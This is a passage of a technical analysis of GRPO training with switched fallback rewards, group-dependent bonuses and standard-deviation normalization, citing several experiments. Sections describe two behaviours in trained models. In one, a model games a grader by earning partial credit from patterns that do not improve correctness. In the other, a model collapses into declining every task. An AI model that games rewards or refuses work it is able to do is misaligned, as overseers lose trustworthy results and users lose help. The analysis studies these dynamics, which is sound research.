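$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\text{RV}}\cdot \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \rVert^2$$

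For a fixed amount of error, halving the reward variance doubles this minimum noise. However, $\sigma^2/\text{RV}$ can never exceed 1, because $\text{RV}$ includes the error variance. The bound is zero for a verifier that makes no random errors, so it is mainly relevant to noisy graders. It also assumes that the trainer knows the true variance, but in practice the trainer estimates it from a handful of rollouts.

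Dividing by a known standard deviation scales a prompt's signal and noise equally, so it doesn't make that prompt's gradient any less reliable. Normalization does harm by giving an unreliable prompt as much weight in the batch as a reliable one.

Wang and colleagues tested a filter that ranks prompts by reward variance and keeps the top ones, which together account for 90% of the variance in the batch. On four tasks with a 3-billion-parameter model, the filter raised peak success rates by an average of 2.4 points with GRPO and 0.8 points with Dr. GRPO. (The paper gives 3.7 as the GRPO average, which doesn't match its figures for the four tasks.) We would expect a smaller gain for Dr. GRPO, since it already gives low-variance groups less weight. But the evidence is weak, because most of the GRPO gain came from one puzzle game, Sokoban. These results also don't favour dropping the division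 in general. Without the filter, Dr. GRPO reached 23.2% on FrozenLake, a navigation task with 0/1 rewards, while GRPO reached 70.9%.

### An ablation with a noisy reward model

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the division directly while developing DARLING, a method that rewards answers for being good and different from the others in their group. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 chat prompts with three different rewards, each with and without the division, and used a reward model to score quality. The first two columns of scores are win rates judged by GPT-4o, and the last is the number of different answers the model gives to the same prompt.

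| Reward | Division | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Yes | 48.7 | 61.1 | 2.08 |
| Quality only | No | 52.6 | 68.1 | 2.28 |
| Quality × unusual wording | Yes | 48.5 | 65.3 | 2.79 |
| Quality × unusual wording | No | 53.8 | 71.9 | 3.59 |
| Quality × different meaning (DARLING) | Yes | 51.6 | 69.7 | 3.35 |
| Quality × different meaning (DARLING) | No | 55.2 | 68.8 | 5.49 |

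Removing the division helped in all but one of these comparisons, and the 0.9-point drop in that one is well within the margin of error. Removing it made little difference in the maths experiments, where the rewards were exact 0/1 marks. We would expect this pattern if the division magnifies grader error.

The reward model scored every group in the ablation, so there was no fallback to test. The ablation also can't prove the mechanism, because removing the division changes the size of the updates as well as the balance between prompts, and a different step size might explain some of the gain. Still, an all-fail group scored by a reward model is much like the groups for these chat prompts, so the result is a good reason to test the division before using it with a noisy fallback.

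### Lucky successes and lucky failures

Even without a fallback, GRPO can give a large advantage to an answer that doesn't deserve it. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu et al., 2026) points out that a lone correct rollout among 16 gets +3.87, while each correct rollout in an evenly split group gets +1. The formula rewards a lucky guess the same as sound reasoning. On a four-option question, random guessing would produce four correct answers in 16 on average, so a lone success is no evidence of reasoning.

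A near miss in an all-fail group can get as large an advantage as a lucky guess, and on hard prompts this happens far more often. At $p = 0.01$, 92% of groups have no success, and each of them has a highest-scoring failure unless the scores tie. A lucky guess has at least passed the verifier, but the highest-scoring failure is favored only because of the grader's score.

Wang, Basu and colleagues propose a remedy called SignBalance, which gives every correct rollout the same advantage, whatever the makeup of its group, and scales the penalties for wrong rollouts to balance the total. A 0.5-billion-parameter model averaged 36.6% on eight maths benchmarks with SignBalance and 34.2% with GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model, tested on a partly different set, averaged 43.8% with SignBalance and 42.8% with GRPO. Some of these benchmarks are tiny, and the 6-point gain on SAT maths, for example, appears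 to come from two questions out of 32.

SignBalance would not fix the fallback problem because it uses only the verifier's marks and gives every failure an advantage of zero when no rollout is correct.

### Ways to keep the fallback small

The next table compares several remedies in groups of eight. The near miss is an answer with partial credit of 0.01 in an all-fail group, and the success is the only correct answer in a mixed group.

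| Normalization | Near miss | Lone success |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| No division | +0.009 | +0.875 |
| Group's standard deviation, but at least 0.1 | +0.09 | +2.65 |
| Standard deviation of the whole batch | +0.04 | +3.74 |
| Normalize each reward separately, then add | +2.65 | +2.65 |
| Divide as usual, then multiply fallback advantages by 0.1 | +0.26 | +2.65 |

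(The batch row assumes that half the groups are like the near-miss group and half are like the group with one success.)

Dropping the division is the simplest remedy. It preserves the intended ratio between a near miss and a success, and it gives groups with clustered scores little weight. But the scale of the fallback then matters. Raw reward-model scores can differ by several points, so without rescaling they would outweigh the verifier's 0 and 1. The DARLING ablation supports this remedy for noisy rewards. With ordinary 0/1 marks, dropping the division seems to make little difference on maths, since Dr. GRPO and GRPO scored within 0.3 points of each other at both model sizes in the SignBalance comparison. The FrozenLake result suggests that other tasks may differ. None of the fallback experiments described so far compares training on the same switched reward with and without the division.

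A floor keeps the usual formula for groups whose scores differ substantially and limits the magnification in the rest. A sensible floor would be at least as large as the grader's typical error, which a designer can estimate by grading the same answers several times. Raising $\epsilon$ to 0.1 has a similar effect but also shrinks the advantage of a lone success from +2.65 to +2.03. Yang and colleagues use a stricter rule that turns the fallback off when the scores barely differ. This cutoff can create a jump, since groups just above it may still get full-size advantages. The variance filter in *RAGEN-2* also has a cutoff, but it compares prompts with each other instead of using a fixed threshold.

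Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps the ratio between a near miss and a success at 1 to 100. But if real successes become rare, the batch's standard deviation shrinks and every advantage grows. In a batch of only near-miss groups, each near miss would again get an advantage of +2.65. Normalizing over the batch is therefore least reliable at the start of training on a hard task, when a fallback has the most groups to score.

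Normalizing each reward separately doesn't help a switched reward, because a uniform group has only the fallback to normalize. It is more useful when two rewards are always on. Li, Zhang and colleagues tried it with quality and diversity, adding the two normalized scores instead of multiplying the raw ones. This version scored 53.2% on AlpacaEval, compared with 55.2% for DARLING and 48.7% for quality alone, and roughly matched DARLING on creative writing.

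Adding the normalized verifier and auxiliary rewards with equal weight can score a wrong answer above correct ones. Suppose four of eight answers are correct, and one wrong answer has a higher auxiliary score than the other seven, which are tied. That wrong answer gets $-1 + 2.65 = +1.65$, while each correct answer gets $+1 - 0.38 = +0.62$. Multiplying the auxiliary part by 0.1 before adding it restores the right order, with −0.74 for the wrong answer and +0.96 for each correct one.

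Normalization can't cancel a weight that is applied afterward. With a weight of 0.1, the fallback's share of the squared advantage at $p = 0.01$ falls from 92% to 11%. The weight doesn't address grader error, because a group whose scores differ by 0.001 still counts as much as any other fallback group. A designer could combine the weight with a floor to address both problems.

RL-ZVP offers the clearest evidence that such a weight matters. It sets the advantages in zero-variance groups directly, so normalization does not cancel its coefficient. Its gain over GRPO depended on choosing that coefficient well.

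## What a switched reward trains the model to do

We need the expected update, rather than the fallback's size, to predict where training leads. A switched reward complicates this update because each rollout's reward depends on the rest of its group.

### Rewards that depend on the group

Gao, Shi and colleagues analyse such rewards in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* and prove that mean-centring changes what training maximizes. They give each possible rollout $y$ two values. Its own value, $\text{own}(y)$, is the reward it can expect for itself. Its externality, $\text{ext}(y)$, is the total reward its $G-1$ groupmates can expect when $y$ is in their group. Raising the group's average reward $J$ requires crediting a rollout with both:

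$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(\text{own}(y) + \text{ext}(y)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

The expected update of GRPO without standard-deviation division is instead proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\text{own}(y) - \tfrac{1}{G-1}\,\text{ext}(y)\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

The proof uses the fact that, up to a constant factor, a mean-centred advantage is the rollout's reward minus its groupmates' mean reward. The expected value of that mean is $\text{ext}(y)/(G-1)$. With an ordinary reward, the externality $\text{ext}(y)$ is the same for every $y$ and drops out. With a group-dependent reward, GRPO favours a rollout for lowering its groupmates' rewards as well as for raising its own, which is why the paper calls it a tournament.

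Suppose a group has two rollouts and both get a bonus for being different from each other. The two bonuses are equal, so subtracting the mean removes them, and GRPO can't train the model to be diverse. GRPO keeps 1/3 of the weight the bonus should have in a group of four, and 3/7 in a group of eight.

The experiments support the theory well. Gao and colleagues fixed their predictions before each experiment. In one, they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to choose among four options so that they could read its probabilities exactly. In all 12 runs for which the theory gives a formula, the four trained probabilities differed from the predicted ones by at most 0.018 in total.

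In another experiment, the reward encouraged the model to reproduce how people in a given country answer survey questions. GRPO with two samples per question settled on the most common answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. Team-GRPO, which corrects the weight on the externality, reduced the error to 0.08. Even with eight samples per question, GRPO's error was still 0.18.

These experiments cover rewards for diversity and for matching a distribution. None of the published methods that Gao and colleagues classify switches to a fallback signal. The calculations below are original and apply their identity to such a switch. No published experiment appears to have tested these calculations directly.

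### The expected update

Suppose a correct rollout earns 1. A wrong one earns $L f(y)$ if the whole group fails and 0 otherwise, where $f$ is the fallback score and $L$ its weight. Let $F$ be the mean fallback score among the model's failures. Without standard-deviation division, the expected update follows in four steps:

1. If the fallback always gave zero, this would be plain GRPO, whose expected update is $(G-1)\nabla p$ when we add up the contributions of all $G$ rollouts.
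2. The fallback changes only all-fail groups, which occur with probability $(1-p)^G$.
3. In an all-fail group, the rollouts are independent draws from the model's failures, and each fallback score depends only on its own rollout. Among failures, then, $f$ is an ordinary reward, and GRPO raises its mean. The expected update is $(G-1)L\nabla F$.
4. Adding the two parts and dropping the common factor gives

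$$\nabla p + L\,(1-p)^G\,\nabla F$$

The third step uses $\log \pi(y)$, but the log-probability of drawing $y$ from the failures is $\log \pi(y) - \log(1-p)$. The extra term is the same for all eight rollouts, and their advantages sum to zero, so it cancels.

The same argument works for a bonus that applies only when every rollout succeeds. If $M$ is the weight of the bonus and $H$ is its mean score among the model's successes, the second term is $M p^G \nabla H$.

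| Success probability p | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the fallback, $(1-p)^8$ | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.06 |

The fallback has nearly its full weight $L$ on a prompt that the model solves in 1% of attempts, but little weight by the time the model solves it in 30%. A bonus for full success has the same weights at $p = 0.99$, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.7 as the fallback has at $p = 0.01$, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3.

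In general, this update is not the gradient of any single objective. An objective gives each policy one value, so a series of changes that ends at the starting policy can't produce a net gain, but under this update it can. Raising $F$ from 0 to 1 while $p = 0.01$ gains $0.92L$. If $p$ then rises to 0.3, lowering $F$ back to 0 loses only $0.06L$. Finally, $p$ returns to 0.01. The contributions from the two changes in $p$ cancel, so the net gain is $0.86L$.

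The exception is when $p$ and $F$ can only change together, for example when the model has only two methods to choose between. Gao and colleagues prove a similar result for rewards that compare rollouts in pairs. This means that a rising average reward is not a reliable sign of progress, and that the order in which a model learns things can affect the policy it ends up with.

### Does failing pay?

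The update contains the gradient of $F$ but not $F$ itself. If a grader adds 0.1 to every failure's score, every reward in an all-fail group and the group mean rise by 0.1, so the advantages don't change. Under mean-centring, then, the update does not reinforce failure itself, however high the fallback scores are.

An algorithm that maximized the group's average reward would behave differently. That average is $J = p + L(1-p)^G F$, and its gradient is

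$$\nabla J = \left[1 - L\,G\,(1-p)^{G-1} F\right]\nabla p + L\,(1-p)^G\,\nabla F$$

If $L\,G\,(1-p)^{G-1}F$ exceeds 1, the bracket is negative, and the first term pushes the success probability down. With $G = 8$, $p = 0.01$ and $LF = 0.2$, the expression equals 1.49. Eight failures receive 0.2 each, for a total reward of 1.6, but if one of those rollouts succeeds instead, the other seven lose their partial credit and the total falls to 1.

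A partial credit of 0.2 is realistic, because the search-agent method *EviBack* gives a failed rollout up to 0.1 for finding enough evidence and up to 0.1 for answer quality.

The next table shows the weight on $\nabla p$ under three ways of computing advantages, with $LF = 0.2$. The method in the middle row subtracts a baseline that does not depend on the group, such as a fixed number.

| Success probability p | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
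|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, centred only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Baseline from outside the group | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| True gradient of the average reward | −0.49 | −0.12 | 0.23 | 0.87 |

With a switched reward, the reversed externality that harms diversity training is protective. A failed response raises its groupmates' expected reward because it leaves the fallback switched on. GRPO counts this against the failed response, and the deduction exactly cancels what that response gains from the fallback's level. Team-GRPO, which follows the true gradient, would be the wrong correction for a switched reward because the first term of its update would make success less likely when the success probability is below about 6.5%.

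The average reward is also a poor metric to monitor, because it can fall as the model improves. With $LF = 0.2$, a model that always fails averages 0.20, while one that succeeds 6.5% of the time averages 0.18. The average doesn't return to 0.20 until the success rate reaches about 14%.

A length penalty that applies only when every answer in the group is correct creates the same problem in reverse. If all eight answers are correct and each loses 0.2, the group's total reward is 6.4. If one is wrong, the penalty disappears and the total rises to 7, which gives the model an incentive to get one wrong. Mean-centring removes this incentive too.

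### A failing method that scores well

Failure in general isn't rewarded, but a method that always fails can displace one that sometimes works if its failures score well on the fallback. Suppose the model chooses between two methods in groups of eight answers. Method A never succeeds, but its answers always score 1 on the fallback. Method B succeeds 5% of the time, and its failures score 0. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that something like method A can arise with process reward models, because the policy can raise its score through generic patterns that the reward model scores highly even when they don't improve correctness.

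Let $x$ be the share of rollouts that use method A. Then $p = 0.05(1-x)$ and $F = x/(1-p)$. As $x$ rises, $p$ falls at a rate of 0.05, while $F$ rises at a rate of $0.95/(1-p)^2$. Putting both into the update, method A spreads if

$$0.95\,L\,(1-p)^6 > 0.05$$

If nearly all rollouts use method B, then $p \approx 0.05$ and the condition is $L > 0.072$. If nearly all use method A, then $p \approx 0$ and the condition is $L > 0.053$. Method A therefore takes over from any starting mix when $L$ is above 0.072, and method B does when $L$ is below 0.053. Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting mix. With $L = 0.06$, for example, method A takes over if it starts with more than 57% of the rollouts.

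As method A spreads, successes become rarer, so all-fail groups become more common and the fallback acts more often, which spreads method A further. In this example, the switched reward drives the success probability to zero. By contrast, Mroueh proves that with verifier rewards alone, an idealized form of GRPO with a KL penalty converges to a higher success probability than the reference model's.

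A permanent fallback would let method A win whenever $L > 0.05$, so the switch adds little protection for a method this weak. It protects stronger methods much more. If method B succeeds with probability $q$, a small share of method A rollouts will spread only if $L > q/(1-q)^7$, a threshold of 0.21 for $q = 0.1$ and 0.95 for $q = 0.2$.

The danger depends mostly on what the grader rewards. The example assumes a grader whose scores are unrelated to eventual success. If a high fallback score instead means that the model has completed a necessary first step, raising $F$ can also help raise $p$ later, as in the two-step problem that Chen, Li and colleagues used to analyse SGPO.

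*EviBack* guards against one version of method A, in which an agent retrieves text that contains the right answer but doesn't support it. Its teacher first judges, without seeing the reference answer, whether the evidence is sufficient. A later step sees the answer but cannot overturn a verdict of "insufficient". When the later step could overturn that verdict, the teacher recognized only 70% of the cases with insufficient evidence.

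### A bonus that limits itself

A bonus at full success has the opposite feedback. Suppose short answers are right 90% of the time and long ones always are. A short answer earns an extra $M$ only if all eight rollouts succeed. With $x$ as the share of short answers, $p = 1 - 0.1x$ and $H = 0.9x/p$, so short answers spread if

$$0.9\,M\,p^6 > 0.1$$

Below $M = 0.111$, short answers disappear and accuracy reaches 100%. Above 0.209, all answers become short and accuracy falls to 90%. Between those values, training settles on a mixture. At $M = 0.15$, for example, accuracy settles at about 95.1%, with 49% of answers short. As more answers become short, more groups contain a failure and lose the bonus, which removes the pressure to shorten further.

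If every short correct answer earned the bonus, whatever the rest of the group did, any $M$ above 0.111 would make all answers short. At $M = 0.15$, the switch avoids about half of the accuracy loss this would cause. The rest is still lost, even though the bonus applies only when every answer in the group is correct.

### The near miss at the boundary

The switch can give the same answer a positive advantage in one group and a negative advantage in another. For example, a near miss may be the only failure in a group of eight rollouts to earn any partial credit. If all eight fail, GRPO with standard-deviation division gives the near miss an advantage of +2.65. If one of the other seven succeeds, the near miss gets −0.38, the same as every other failure.

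On a prompt with $p \approx 0.09$, the near miss's seven groupmates all fail about half the time. With a partial credit of 0.1 and no division by the standard deviation, the near miss then has an advantage of +0.0875, but if exactly one groupmate succeeds, its advantage is −0.125. In a group of eight correct answers, a brevity bonus gives a single long answer an advantage of −2.65 with the division. If one of its groupmates fails, the long answer gets +0.38.

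The reversal is defensible because a verified success is better evidence than a grader's opinion and should take precedence when one is available. The near miss may also be discouraged less than its negative advantage suggests. If it starts with the same steps as the success, those steps receive +2.65 from the success and −0.38 from the near miss. The switch also never reverses the order of two failures, since it ranks the near miss above the other failures in all-fail groups and equal to them in mixed groups.

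The switched reward penalizes useful work in failed rollouts when the successful rollout doesn't share it. For example, the success may be a lucky shortcut, while a near miss uses a sound method and makes an error in the last line. The update then makes the sound method less likely. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, describe the same weakness in plain GRPO, which penalizes the good steps of a failed solution along with the bad one.

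Giving each step its own credit is the obvious remedy, but it can take a lot of compute. Singh and colleagues scored the steps of each rollout by sampling continuations from several points and counting how many reached the right answer. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method scored 1.5 points higher than plain GRPO after the same number of updates, but the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. Plain GRPO finished 14.3 points ahead when both methods could generate the same number of tokens, and 7.8 points ahead when they had the same training time. Using fewer continuations narrowed the gap but didn't close it. For a near miss in a mixed group, it may therefore be better to accept the penalty than to spend compute correcting it.

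### Thresholds short of unanimity

Moving the threshold away from full success or full failure weakens the protection. If the brevity bonus in the example above applies when at least seven of eight answers are correct, all answers become short once $M$ exceeds 0.125 instead of 0.209. At $M = 0.15$, accuracy then falls to 90% instead of settling near 95%. If the fallback also scores failures in groups with one success, method A can displace method B once $L$ exceeds 0.052 instead of 0.072. In both cases, allowing one exception removes most of the switch's advantage over a permanent bonus.

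The signal's average level also matters now, because the group contains both right and wrong answers. If a length penalty lowers the reward for correct answers by 0.2 on average in a group with seven successes, the average gap between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 0.8. In an all-success group, subtracting the group mean would remove the same 0.2.

Some published rules change which answers receive a signal at the threshold, as well as its size. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025) proposes a penalty for overlong answers that, on prompts of medium difficulty, applies to the correct answers if they outnumber the wrong ones and to the wrong answers otherwise. In a group of eight, overlong correct answers are therefore penalized when five answers are correct but not when four are, so chance variation in a single rollout can determine whether the model learns to shorten correct or wrong answers.

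*Plan Right, Then Plan Tight* (2026), which trains a planner for embodied tasks, has a milder jump. It rewards answers close in length to the shortest known correct one, within 200 tokens for easy tasks and 400 for hard ones. A group pass rate of 0.5 separates easy from hard. Crossing that threshold changes how strict the length reward is, but the reward applies to correct answers on both sides. In GRPO-λ, Dai and colleagues penalize length only in a batch's most successful groups, so the threshold moves with the batch.

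A designer can avoid the group dependence by basing the switch on earlier results. *AALC* (2025) phases in its length reward smoothly as accuracy on a separate validation set approaches a target. The current rollouts can't affect that accuracy, so at any step each reward depends only on its own rollout, and the usual justification for mean-centring applies. However, the length reward is phased in for all prompts together, including those the model still fails.

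### What standard-deviation division changes

For a plain verifier reward, dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective to a different function of $p$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that in the limit of large groups, GRPO climbs

$$2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

whereas the centred-only version climbs $p$. The slope of this function is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at $p = 0.5$ and about 10 at $p = 0.01$ or 0.99. Both functions are highest at $p = 1$, so they agree about the ideal policy for a single prompt.

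Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove the same formula in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* and warn that normalization rescales any term added to the reward beforehand, so training no longer maximizes the intended sum. Their example is a KL penalty, which they add to the advantages instead.

The arcsine approximation describes switched rewards poorly, however, because it assumes very large groups. As $G$ grows, all-fail groups disappear for any $p$ above zero, and so does the fallback. The approximation is also inaccurate on hard prompts with groups of ordinary size. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* proves that for small $p$ the correctness signal is at most proportional to $p$, whereas in the large-group formula it shrinks only as $\sqrt{p}$. With groups of eight at $p = 0.01$, the actual weight on $\nabla p$ is 2.6, about a quarter of the arcsine value.

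For a finite group and a fallback score of 0 or 1, the expected update with division is

$$w(p)\,\nabla p + (1-p)^G\, w(F)\,\nabla F, \qquad w(u) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{k(G-k)}\right]}{G\,u(1-u)}$$

where $k$ is the number of successes in $G$ independent attempts with probability $u$. The weight $L$ has vanished, for the reason given in the discussion of normalization. With $p = 0.01$ and near misses making up 10% of failures, the weights on $\nabla p$ and $\nabla F$ are 2.6 and 2.1. Without the division, and with $L = 0.1$, they would be 1 and 0.09.

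This makes both examples worse. In the brevity example, any bonus that isn't tiny compared with $\epsilon$ makes all answers short, so accuracy falls to 90%. In the other example, a fallback of any size lets method A spread unless method B succeeds more than about 22% of the time:

| Treatment of the fallback | Method B resists if its success rate exceeds |
|---|---|
| No division, $L = 0.01$ | 0.9% |
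| No division, $L = 0.1$ | 6% |
| No division, $L = 1$ | 20% |
| Division, any $L$ | 22% |
| Division, then multiply fallback advantages by 0.1 | 7% |

The table assumes groups of eight in which method A is still rare. The same percentages show when a lone near miss stops gaining on average, because its positive advantages in all-fail groups no longer outweigh its negative ones in mixed groups. *EviBack* uses the treatment in the last row.

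### Evidence from trained models

Experiments on language models have tested the tournament identity, but the evidence on switched rewards is indirect. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether failing can be advantageous. In its experiments, a model can decline a task instead of risking an error. The reward is 1 for success, $c$ for declining and 0 for an error. The reward for declining doesn't depend on the group, so this is a permanent fallback, and the value of $c$ does matter.

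In all three of their settings, standard policy-gradient training could collapse into always declining:

- A small network that navigated mazes collapsed at every tested $c$ of 0.3 or more. At 0.1 it stopped using the fallback altogether, and at 0.2 it kept some successes but soon stopped improving.
- Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on maths with $c = 0.4$, ended up abstaining on every training problem.
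- A 4-billion-parameter model playing Minesweeper with $c = 0.5$ ended with no wins and no errors.

The maze results resemble the competition between methods A and B. Arora and colleagues found that the model could learn a useful policy if the reward for declining was lower than its current success rate. They attribute the collapse to vanishing gradients. Once a model nearly always declines, it samples too few successes to recover. Their remedy maximizes a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of succeeding and of avoiding errors. With it, the maths model succeeded 21% of the time and abstained 58% of the time.

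A switch should make this kind of collapse less likely. With a permanent reward of 0.4, declining beats any attempt that succeeds less than 40% of the time. If declining received a reward of 0.4 only when no rollout in a group of eight succeeded, the threshold would be about 14%, according to the formula for method B. This would be easy to test in the same maze. But the formula considers each prompt separately, and a language model that learns to decline hard problems may start declining easy ones too.

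The evidence on brevity is mixed. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* trained Qwen3-1.7B with a bonus for short correct answers, using groups of 16 and standard-deviation division. Because of the division, the bonus supplies the whole signal in all-success groups, as *LEAD* also notes. The model started at 88.8% on MATH-500 with about 5,550 tokens per answer. One run ended at 84.4% with 2,255 tokens, and another with a different seed collapsed to 59.6% with 591 tokens. The brevity example predicts pressure toward short answers even when they are less accurate, but it does not predict which run will collapse or when.

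Three further runs added a length term for wrong answers, with weights from 0.01 to 0.10, and all three collapsed. The paper attributes this to the extra term, on the grounds that all-fail groups turn even a tiny length penalty into explosive updates, but this explanation has several problems. If half of all runs collapse anyway, all three would collapse by chance one time in eight. No advantage in a group of 16 can exceed 3.87, so the updates can be large but not explosive. The reward formula, as printed, subtracts more from short wrong answers than from long ones, which should make wrong answers longer. Either the code differs from the formula or something else caused the collapses.

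*EviBack* is the best available test of a real all-fail switch. In the first eight steps of an ordinary training run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 353 of 512 groups contained no correct answer, so the fallback could have rewarded failure in many groups. When the designers trained a model of the same size with the switch, the share of groups that needed the fallback fell from 64.4% to 55.3%, and the share of rollouts with a correct answer rose from 19.2% to 29.5%.

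The model evidently did not learn to fail for partial credit. This agrees with the calculation that a fallback's level has no effect under mean-centring, but we would also expect it if the fallback rewards useful searches. In an audit of failed rollouts from the ordinary run, 16.7% had given an answer that was right in substance but didn't match the reference wording, and rewarding those can only help. Separating the explanations would require repeating the run twice, once with a constant added to every fallback score, which should change nothing, and once with a score that favours some harmless but useless habit, which should become more common.
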